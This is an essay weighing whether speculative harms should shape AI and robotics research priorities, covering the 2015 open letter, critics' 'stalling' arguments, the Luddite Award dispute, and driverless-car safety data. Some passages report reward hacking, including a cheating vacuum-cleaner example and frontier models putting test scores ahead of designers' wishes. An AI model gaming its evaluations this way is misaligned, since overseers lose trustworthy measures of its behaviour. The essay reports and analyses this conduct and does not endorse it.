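# Should concern about speculative harms shape what AI and robotics engineers work on?

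## What is being asked, and how the dispute began

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics disagree about whether harms that have not yet happened should influence what they build. Concern about such harms is older than the current technology, but the dispute took its present form in January 2015, when many of the field's best-known researchers signed an open letter about the purposes of their work. The dispute is about research priorities, meaning what researchers, laboratories and funders work on, in what order, and with how much money and staff. This question is narrower than whether AI is dangerous, since two people can agree on the odds of a disaster and still disagree about whether an engineer designing a robot gripper should work differently because of them.

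### How research priorities come about

A researcher may choose a problem out of curiosity, because it looks solvable, or because solving it might do some good, but other people limit the choice. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which examines the values behind machine-learning research, lists reviewers' tastes and the interests of universities, funding agencies and companies among the influences.

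Grants are the most visible of these. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the US National Science Foundation held its total funding steady in fiscal year 2025 but made about 20% fewer new grants, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. They argue that where promotion depends on winning grants, academics may reasonably pursue fundable work over the work they think most important. They present this as a concern to be tested. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026), an article about AI in medical imaging, says more bluntly that the values of governments and granting agencies often determine the research topic, and that those values can have little to do with what scientists stand to learn.

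Company strategy matters unusually much in AI because companies build nearly all the large systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Cost is a large part of the reason. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, these groups can still study small models and efficient methods, but they may be unable to check or challenge companies' claims about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). An academic worried about those systems might therefore have no way to act on that concern.

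Hiring pulls in the same direction. The share of AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). It is less clear how much the move changes what researchers work on. Many of those interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) said that leaving academia had not fundamentally changed the type of research they did, though those at start-ups acknowledged more applied goals. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports evidence that the shift to industry has since affected the focus of AI safety research.

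Publishing rules also influence what researchers work on and what they share. Reviewers decide what counts as a contribution, so a researcher may pick a popular new model mainly to improve the odds of an influential paper. Employers decide what their researchers can publish. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and the World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* welcomed the promise. Stanford HAI now lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose the training code or size of several of their largest models.

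The question may be more relevant to funders and companies than to individual engineers. An engineer who turns down a project changes little if a colleague takes it on instead. This depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one researcher or laboratory declined it. A funder that rewrites the terms of a grant programme, or a company that reassigns a department, changes what many people work on at once.

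### Possible harms and observed ones

A speculative harm is one that someone argues is possible before anyone has observed it. A harm is demonstrated once people have observed it, in use or in a realistic test, so a speculative harm can later become a demonstrated one. In this report, calling a harm speculative is not a criticism and does not imply that the harm is likely or unlikely.

Self-driving cars are the robotics example. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda that first circulated in January 2015, asked how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property. They also imagined that the cars might halve the roughly 40,000 annual US traffic deaths and their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits. Both cases were hypothetical, but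 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* now describes autonomous vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. People can now count the injuries the cars cause or prevent.

The AI example turned out less well. In reinforcement learning, a system earns a numerical reward for doing what its designers want, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. Russell and colleagues expected that very capable systems would try to manipulate the reward instead of doing the job. Their agenda illustrates the problem with a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. In late 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* reported that frontier models have shown a tendency to put a good score on an evaluation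 ahead of their designers' wishes, most visibly in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Gaming a test is less serious than seizing control of the reward signal, so the prediction has not fully come true, but real systems now behave like the hypothetical vacuum cleaner.

Sceptics can cite one of these cases and worriers another, but nobody in 2015 could have said with confidence which was which. In general, priorities based only on demonstrated harm will always lag behind the projects that cause it, while responding to every speculative harm means devoting money and careers to things that never happen. Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to do better than either approach by assessing a technology's likely effects while research on it is still under way.

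The benefit-first stance is another answer to the same difficulty. It means choosing projects for the good they are expected to do and dealing with harms as they appear. Many engineers hold this view without naming it. A contributor to Robohub's *Robotics needs to get political* (2015) wrote that most roboticists have high ideals and firmly believe their robots will benefit society. In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said that "we can easily change direction should new existential threats appear." The stance depends heavily on that change being easy. It also has to address dual use, the potential for the same research to serve both beneficial and harmful ends, because a team's good reasons for starting a project do not bind the people who later use the results.

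### What concern can do to a project

Suppose a team is building a robot to lift hospital patients, and someone argues that a future version could crush one. The team might add safety work by hiring two people to study the problem while the project continues as planned. It might change the project's direction, for example by giving the robot weaker arms and leaving a nurse at the controls. It might also delay, keeping the robot out of hospitals until it has the test results, or stop the project altogether.

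These effects can overlap. Safety work adds to a project without displacing other work only if the money is new; on a fixed budget, the two new people take the place of two others. A stop can turn out to be a long delay. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that could end once there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

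Still, the distinctions matter, because most people in the dispute accept added safety work and disagree about the rest. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and among the best-known critics of worry about AI, told an audience in 2016 that he did not object to others forming committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in January 2026 that "doomsday" talk discourages necessary investment in AI safety, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams "doomsday" AI narratives* (Çelebi, 2026). His complaint implies that safety work is worth paying for. People agree much less about delay, though The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reported that some industry leaders were requesting it by September 2026. A fair amount of the dispute arises because one side mistakes calls for more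 safety work for calls to stop development.

### The open letter of January 2015

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk said AI was probably the biggest existential threat. Such warnings were already common by that November, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered them in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) with the advice "relax. Chill." He thought people who had these fears misunderstood how far off machines with their own intentions were.

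In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It announced the resulting open letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total later passed 8,000. The signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the heads of several large industrial and university laboratories, and Huang.

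The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It notes that AI research had mostly dealt with techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and it asks researchers to work on making AI good for society as well as more capable. It does not ask anyone to pause or abandon anything. The agenda by Russell and colleagues was attached to it, and most of the agenda's short-term list is ordinary engineering and policy: forecasting which jobs machines will take over, settling who is liable for a driverless car, proving that software meets its specification, checking that the specification was right, keeping attackers out, and letting a human take back control when something goes wrong. The long-term list extends the technical problems to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

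The agenda justifies its long-term items by analogy with insurance. A homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance without thinking a fire likely, and a modest investment in making very capable AI robust likewise needs only a non-negligible chance that somebody will build it. The agenda adds that few could confidently call that chance negligible, given that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. This is a good argument for added safety work, but it can't support more than that, because the risk of fire is a reason to insure a house and not a reason to leave it unbuilt. Anyone who wants to redirect or stop a project needs further premises about how bad the harm would be and whether it could be undone.

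Funding for the letter's programme came quickly. On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for research grants, with the institute administering the money, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

Ng gave the critics their best-known line when he said, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He was claiming both that the danger is far away, perhaps hundreds of years, and that nobody yet knows how to work on it productively. Only the second claim contradicts the letter, which says there are concrete directions to pursue today.

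Many signatories shared at least some of Ng's doubts about the danger. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed early, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (2015) that society-threatening AI was probably still some way off. He noted that researchers had been saying "another 30 or 40 years" for 30 or 40 years, which is a useful counterweight to the Rutherford story. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder and signatory, called fears of AI subjugating humanity "preposterous", according to Ashley Allen's *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering*. Both founders of the start-up Vicarious signed, yet the company was doing nothing about superintelligence, according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Signing the letter is therefore evidence that someone favoured more safety research, but only weak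 evidence that they were alarmed.

The critics also worried about the future. Ng's bigger worry was that machines would displace workers faster than industrialization had, which in 2015 was largely a forecast. MediaWell, summarizing the 2026 AI Index, wrote that this had "moved from prediction to reality". Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Sherman that developers should give a central role to worries such as trading algorithms crashing the economy or power grids overreacting and shutting down. He was distinguishing near harms from distant ones. People on all sides still confuse this with the distinction between observed and unobserved harms.

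The dispute still became heated. Russell and colleagues reported that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", which they vigorously contested, and a quarrel soon followed over a mock prize called the Luddite Award. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, wrote that she and her colleagues "spend dinner parties explaining that we are not evil".

Since then, people have taken four main positions, and many hold more than one. The first, the stalling argument, is that attention to possible harms slows useful development, including work on safety. The second is that declining to work on a useful technology also harms people, who suffer when it comes late or never comes. The third is that the harms AI does now deserve more money and attention than harms someone has only imagined. The fourth is that certain possible harms are grave enough to justify redirecting a project, or ruling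 it out, before anything has gone wrong.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because there may be less time left to change direction. The research group METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, although Mother Jones noted that OpenAI's data showed only a small increase on a similar measure. Later that month Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that employees at both companies feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the debate had extended to whether the companies should keep training new models at all.

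## The argument that attention to possible harms stalls development

According to the stalling argument, talk of disaster frightens the people who fund AI, regulate it or might have worked on it, and they then hold the technology back. Many who make the argument add that the delay also makes AI less safe, because engineers learn to make machines safe by building them. People have made the argument in roughly the same form since 2015.

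The most careful version of this argument comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by the first panel of 17 members, including Rodney Brooks, warned that if society met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow its development or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe and reliable. The panel had found no imminent threat to humankind, though it looked only as far as 2030 and mostly at specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But it also hoped its report would start conversations about how society should shape AI, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a later account of the project.

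Jensen Huang has been the argument's most prominent recent advocate. He made it repeatedly in 2026 while he was Nvidia's president and chief executive. According to Nvidia, he held both posts until he resigned on 12 November.

### How alarm is supposed to slow the work

Attention to possible harms could stall development most directly by reducing funding. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in December 2015 that science-fiction scenarios make it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support AI research. He wrote that a continued campaign against AI could end funding for everything except work on controlling it (The Kurzweil Library, *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’*, 2015). TechSpot reports that Huang made a similar complaint about lost investment in safety on the No Priors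 podcast in January 2026, and put the pessimistic share of the messaging at 90%.

AI researchers have some reason to fear a sudden loss of funding, because it has happened before. AI100's short history of the field describes how funding dried up in the mid-1980s, a period now known as the AI winter. But funders left then because the field had produced no significant practical successes. The episode is good evidence that funders can abandon AI quickly, but it doesn't show that fear of AI's possible harms would make them do so.

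Atkinson also expected legislators to turn against AI, since none of them would want to be remembered as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". The incentive he describes is real, because a politician who backs AI will share the credit if it works but may take much of the blame if it doesn't. Even a little public fear could therefore make restriction the safer vote.

The AI100 panel thought pressure for tougher regulation was inevitable, and worried that scare-mongering would direct it at technologies that could benefit everyone. It had some evidence that strict rules can backfire, from a multi-year study of privacy law. The study found that detailed requirements in countries such as Spain and France led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines, while broader mandates in the United States and Germany, with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, led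 companies to hire privacy staff and change how they worked. This is a reason to write rules carefully, but it doesn't show that alarm produces bad rules, because the study compared styles of regulation, not levels of fear, and companies in the more successful countries still faced demanding laws. The panel also saw the opposite danger, that officials without technical expertise would rely on the industry's assurances and approve something nobody had properly checked.

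Huang's position on the law is more sweeping. In a July 2026 interview with Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. Taken literally, that would rule out legislating against any speculative harm, however likely or severe. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang said in September that governments should hold companies accountable under existing law before rushing into new rules for AI.

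Alarm might deprive the field of researchers as well as money, possibly by diverting those already in it. Brooks, writing on Robohub in 2014, called worry about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time" and told his colleagues to get on with inventing better AI. Andrew Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that fears of killer AI were already causing policymakers and leaders "to misallocate resources to address a phantom". If funding shifted as Atkinson predicted, that would also divert researchers, since many would follow the remaining grants into work on control.

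Alarm may also keep newcomers out of the field. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang said in September 2026 that dire forecasts could scare young people away from college. He was referring to the fear that AI would take the jobs they were studying for, which calls for a different answer than the fear of extinction. People who argue that attention to possible harms stalls development often treat all pessimism about AI as one thing, which makes it hard to tell which warnings they want to hear less of.

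The AI100 panel's phrase about driving AI underground could plausibly mean at least two things. Work might move to places with fewer rules, and the panel did warn that poor regulation could push innovation to other jurisdictions. This implies that if one country held back, another would do the work instead, and by 2026 people usually had China in mind. Or the work might stay where it is and become less visible. A company that expects every failure it reports to become a headline has a reason to report fewer failures, and possibly to look for fewer. This second effect seems more worrying for frontier AI, because a disappointing test result is much easier to hide than the data centres needed to train the largest models.

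The last route ought to trouble the people who care most about safety. If engineers learn to make a system safe mainly by building it, slowing development also delays what they learn about safety. Brooks points out that people had flown winged aircraft for over a century before researchers could land one on a branch as a bird does. They managed it by working out the mathematics of stalling, with faster computers playing only a supporting part. He expected AI to advance in the same way, through long work on particular problems. When the 2015 research agenda gave its example of a cheating vacuum cleaner, researchers could do little more than describe the problem. They can now run experiments on real models that game their tests, but only because somebody built those models.

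Learning by building works only if early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to study. A toy aircraft hitting a branch meets both conditions. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether failures in frontier AI do too.

Nearly all of these routes also start with a frightened public, but the public in 2016 may have been less frightened than the argument supposes. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI had nonetheless grown in recent years. Coverage in one newspaper is a poor proxy for the mood of funders and legislators, but Fast and Horvitz did at least measure it, whereas Huang's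 90% sounds like a figure of speech.

### Why Brooks and Ng thought the worry premature

Brooks and Ng said less about public panic than Atkinson did. They mainly complained that the danger was too remote to deserve anyone's time.

Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that such a machine would need its own intentions, a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them, and the ability to act on the world better than they could. He considered the Roomba, the floor-cleaning robot from his previous company, perhaps the most wilful robot at the time, yet it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, 30 years of work might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

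Brooks's article also contains the best argument against his own timetable. He cites a review of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had predicted no better than anyone else, and the forecasts tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone is guessing. That is fair, but it means his own estimate of "most likely, centuries" is also a guess, and a weak basis for telling other people what to ignore.

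Ng relied more on the limits of the technology. He wrote that nearly all the economic value of deep learning still came from systems that learn from labelled examples, and that he saw no realistic path from those systems to a threat to humanity. He told Splinter that he saw no such path from the software that people like him were shipping, either. His argument was stronger than Brooks's in that it rested on what engineers could observe, but weaker in that he also wrote that everyone in the field was hoping for a breakthrough none of them could predict.

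Both men were answering a fear of machines that turn evil. Stephen Hawking said in October 2015 that this was the wrong fear. In answers to Reddit users, summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), he said the real risk was competence, not malice, because a very capable AI would be good at achieving its goals whether or not they matched ours. He compared such an AI to someone who runs a hydroelectric project and has nothing against the ants whose anthill is in the way. His argument removes hatred from Brooks's list of requirements but doesn't address Brooks's doubt about how soon machines would be that capable.

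Ng worried about job losses, and wrote that the people who create AI should take responsibility for solving the problems they will cause. A harm that was still speculative therefore influenced his view of AI researchers' responsibilities. He objected to worrying about one particular harm, which he found far-fetched, but not to thinking ahead in general.

### The Luddite Award and the reply

On 21 December 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, which goes to whoever it judges has done the most to obstruct innovation. The award is named after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. The nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots and "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, along with states that limited automatic licence-plate readers and a paper industry that opposed electronic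 labelling.

The alarmists won the award in January with 27% of an online vote. ITIF's announcement said that their warnings distracted people from AI's enormous benefits and could discourage public and private investment. Atkinson said that Elon Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, and granted that it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including in research to make it safe. He objected to what Musk said in public, not to what Musk funded. The 2014 award had gone to four states that stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers.

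Other writers thought the award was unfair. Gizmodo agreed with ITIF about most of the other nominees but argued that ITIF's fears were overstated, since billions were then going into AI research. A critic in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the whole exercise dumb and objected that not all innovation is good.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the research agenda, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied within three days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the letters ITIF was attacking, and that these researchers wanted to ensure that AI research continued by keeping it beneficial. They also argued that "Luddite" would lose its meaning if it applied to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of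 computer science and control theory, who had both pointed out that superhuman machines could be a problem.

This is an accurate account of the January letter, but it doesn't really answer Atkinson's point, which was about the effect of the warnings. People with excellent motives can still frighten a legislator. The motives have also changed since then. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from Tegmark's institute would leave most AI research alone, but it does call for some of it to stop, and a critic could reasonably say that ITIF predicted this.

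A second open letter in 2015 called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Atkinson replied that robots would reduce the risk to soldiers and might even reduce civilian deaths. Russell and Tegmark then compared the letter's signatories to the biologists and chemists who supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Biology and chemistry later flourished, and the bans did not harm American security.

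The comparison is good evidence against the claim that banning one application harms the field around it, but weaker evidence about broader restrictions. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons prohibit a purpose and leave nearly all of biology and chemistry lawful, whereas a limit on how capable AI systems may become would affect useful and harmful applications alike. The history also gives some support to the AI100 panel's fear about work going underground, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. That programme counts against the treaty's effectiveness, but it doesn't contradict Russell and Tegmark's claim that biology survived.

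Their remaining points were about long-term safety research, which Atkinson considered premature because fully autonomous AI was more like a century away than a decade. They replied that AI researchers' predictions in surveys ranged from never to not very far off. They added that the hardest questions about control might take decades to answer, so it made sense to start before anyone needed the answers. Without those answers, they argued, the field might slow down anyway, because a few local failures could destroy public confidence in AI. Their example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes as automated trading amplified the fall.

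This uses Atkinson's own reasoning against him. If a physicist's warning can make funders and legislators nervous enough to abandon AI, an accident would presumably make them more nervous. The AI100 panel similarly noted the following year that crashes involving self-driving cars would attract more attention than ordinary crashes, even if they were rarer. But Russell and Tegmark did not estimate how much a control failure would slow the field, and their example of the Flash Crash is not especially good, because automated trading continued afterward. Their point that AI received record investment during two years of heated debate is better evidence, although investment might have grown faster without the debate.

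They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide risks to humanity to protect their funding. He had not put it that way, but a researcher who sincerely believes the danger is real can't stop being alarmed on request, so it is hard to see how such a researcher could follow his argument except by keeping quiet.

### From public alarm to an engineer's own choices

If the stalling argument is entirely right about the public, it most directly supports advice about speech, such as not attaching numbers to disasters when there is little evidence for them. Huang has a point here. When the podcast host Ezra Klein raised an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing societal collapse, Huang answered that it was not grounded in research. As Scribner noted, Hinton himself had told CNN a month earlier that such estimates amount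 to a wild guess.

Nothing yet follows about what engineers should build. The team with the patient-lifting robot can give it weaker arms without any investor or senator hearing about it. The conclusion that possible harms shouldn't influence the team's choices requires a further premise connecting those private choices to the damage that public alarm is supposed to do.

One candidate premise is that private choices don't stay private. This is partly true, particularly at large companies. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and caused widespread public unease, according to Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. But he had also warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An engineer who quietly prefers one project to another causes no such unease, so this premise is at most a reason for discretion.

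Brooks and Ng argue instead that time spent on the harm is wasted. This premise applies directly to engineers. If a danger is centuries away and nobody can do useful work on it, an engineer should ignore it, whatever the public's mood. But the conclusion then depends entirely on the forecast, and it covers only the harm that was forecast. Brooks's own robots show how little the argument generalises. Baxter, the factory robot his company was then selling, could tell when it had collided with a person and would immediately stop and back away. Somebody at the company had evidently thought about what the arm might do to a worker and changed the machine accordingly. Industrial robots had injured people before, so the danger was not hard to imagine, but the company still chose to design around an injury it hoped would never happen.

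The argument's most promising premise is that people learn to make technology safe by building it. A team that avoids a risky project, out of fear or for any other reason, loses the chance to learn how to make that project safe. But this premise only supports building in ways that let people learn, which usually means starting small, testing, and keeping the ability to undo mistakes. Possible harms therefore still affect what engineers build, and especially the order in which they build it.

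Huang appears to accept a version of this. He wants companies to put engineering resources into safety and verification, and he told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", according to Hong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could agree with that and still think the industry is going too fast. In an essay published on 12 September, quoted by Hindustan Times, he called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly because AI now helps to build its successors, so the models could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control them. If he is right, building is no longer a reliable way to learn, because the next system arrives before anyone has understood the last one.

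Using the word "stalls" as a criticism also assumes that slowing development is bad. Russell and Tegmark denied in 2015 that they wanted to slow AI research, so accusing them of slowing it was a meaningful criticism. Telling Amodei in 2026 that his warnings might slow AI development only tells him that they might have their intended effect. Showing that he is wrong requires evidence that the danger is smaller than he thinks or that delay would do more harm than it would prevent, and the stalling argument alone provides neither. Huang tries to show that the danger is smaller by putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. That forecast is much more confident than the one he criticised Hinton for making, and he offered no more research to support it.

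The argument may even support paying attention to possible harms. If frightened funders and legislators are the main obstacle to progress, engineers who want progress should be especially keen to foresee the accidents that would frighten them. The AI100 panel seems to have thought along these lines, since it warned about fear of AI but did not infer that engineers should ignore possible harms. It intended its report to help researchers, institutions and funders set priorities and consider ethical issues, and it recommended more public and private money for studying AI's effects on safety, privacy and fairness. The main obstacles it identified to such research were American laws on computer fraud and copyright, which have little to do with fear of AI but might deter outsiders from examining companies' systems. According to Stanford HAI, a later panel concluded in 2021 that computer scientists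 must work with social scientists and lawyers to minimise AI's pitfalls.

### Who stands to gain

Most of the people making the stalling argument had money or a career in AI. Brooks was the founder, chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics, and his article first appeared on the company's site. Ng ran research at Baidu and chaired Coursera, and he hoped its online courses would help workers displaced by AI. Eric Horvitz, who endowed AI100 with his wife, managed a Microsoft research laboratory, as GeekWire reported, and the panel included a Microsoft employee. Huang owned about 3.61% of Nvidia when he stepped down, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). With Nvidia worth $4 trillion, that stake is worth roughly $140 billion, and its value depends heavily on AI chip sales.

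The people issuing warnings have interests too. Tegmark's institute distributed Musk's research grants, and researchers who study how to control AI would benefit if, as Atkinson feared, funders supported only that work. Axios reported that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies' campaigns about risk could entrench their position in the market. Huang said that the industry's predictions of doom made no sense to him, so the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

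That inference is bad, and using Nvidia's share price to dismiss Huang would be equally bad. Speakers can be right even when a claim serves their interests, whether a chip seller says that legislators overreact or a company that would benefit from regulation says that its models are dangerous. Interests matter more when a speaker is asking for trust. Readers can check the AI100 panel's comparison of privacy laws against the study it came from, whoever paid for the panel, but they have no way to check Huang's zero, so it is reasonable to give it less weight. Admissions against a speaker's interests deserve more weight, and Huang made one in the January podcast. He said that it was too simplistic to call everything the "doomers" say irrelevant, and that many of them were saying very sensible things, according to Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*.

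## The argument that avoiding work also causes harm

The stalling argument assumes that slower development is bad. A second argument is meant to support this assumption by showing that people suffer when a useful technology comes late or never comes. An engineer who turns down a promising project because of a speculative harm may spare some people and fail others, so turning it down is not automatically the safe choice.

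People harmed by the lack of a technology are much harder to see than people harmed by a product. If a robot injures a patient, there is an accident report and probably a lawsuit, but nobody blames the team that decided not to build a lifting robot when a tired nurse drops a patient. Often nobody can identify the people affected, even in hindsight. If a safer car would have prevented a third of last year's road deaths, we still couldn't tell which people it would have saved. Officials, companies and engineers therefore have a reason to fear causing harm more than failing to prevent it, even when the failure would kill more people.

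### Research as a duty, and the trouble with worst cases

The bioethicist John Harris gave a moral argument for this view in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005). He starts from the principle, which most people accept, that anyone who can prevent serious harm to others without an unreasonable burden should do so, and that anyone who could have helped but didn't shares responsibility for what follows. Because medical research prevents serious harm, he concludes that people ought to support it and sometimes volunteer for it. Harris also argues that it is unfair to contribute nothing to research, since everyone alive benefits from research that earlier generations carried out and took part in.

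The controversial step is about responsibility. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and an engineer may well feel more responsible for a pedestrian her car hits than for one it would have avoided if she had built it. But this only makes the harm of not building count for less. If a death that someone fails to prevent counts for a tenth as much as a death they cause, failing to prevent 10,000 deaths is still as bad as causing 1,000.

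A bigger limitation is that Harris's duty doesn't require work on any particular project. An engineer who drops one useful line of work for another still does her share of research, and "a reasonable cost" presumably includes the risk to bystanders. His argument is therefore a reason against doing nothing, but it offers engineers little help in choosing between two promising projects.

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, applied similar benefit-first reasoning to regulation in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that if policymakers plan around worst cases, the best cases will never happen. He would let innovators proceed unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. The main effect of this rule is to put the burden of proof on people who are worried about an invention.

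James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument about robots in The Week's *Our fear of killer robots might doom us all*. He was responding to a letter in which about 100 AI and robotics researchers asked the United Nations to ban or limit autonomous weapons. He wrote that a society that gives up smart robots for fear of killer ones will probably also go without autonomous cars and a thousand other inventions. He pointed out that military money had helped produce computers, aircraft and the internet. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who signed the letter, feared instead that turning AI into a weapon would hold back its good uses.

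Pethokoukis also asked what president would want to explain to a dead soldier's parents why an autonomous drone hadn't gone on the mission instead. The question is effective because it makes readers picture someone a technology didn't save, and the people harmed by a decision not to build something are usually hard to picture.

Thierer and Pethokoukis are right that best cases deserve as much attention as worst cases, but best cases don't deserve more. Nobody has observed the benefits of a technology that hasn't been built. Someone who dismisses a 10–20% chance of societal collapse as a guess can't consistently treat the lives a hypothetical machine would save as a fact. Driverless cars are an unusually good test of the argument because researchers first modeled the harm of waiting for them and can now compare the cars' record with that of human drivers.

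### Driverless cars, modelled and measured

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model built by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute. They compared what happens if Americans can buy driverless cars as soon as the cars are slightly safer than human drivers with what happens if regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect.

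In the early-release scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve as they drive more miles, so by 2035 they are about 90% safer, and after 40 years they account for 80% of the miles Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the cautious scenario, the near-perfect cars don't go on sale until 2040. Buyers adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of the delay.

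The cautious regulators gain very little by waiting. Their cars are nearly perfect in 2040, but the early-release cars reach that standard in 2035, after saving lives for 15 years. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, though not always in the first years.

These results depend on the cars learning from the extra miles, and on the public tolerating the crashes they have in the meantime. Kalra was unsure the public would. She warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and she thought the right time to release the cars was between the two scenarios. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle start-up, and said he had no influence on the research.

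Neither scenario came true. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but that year Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. It later expanded to other cities. Because Waymo runs the cars itself in areas it has mapped, it could start with a small number and learn from them, without first perfecting them or selling them to the public.

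The best outside evidence on their safety is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Crash rates are hard to compare because until 2025 companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

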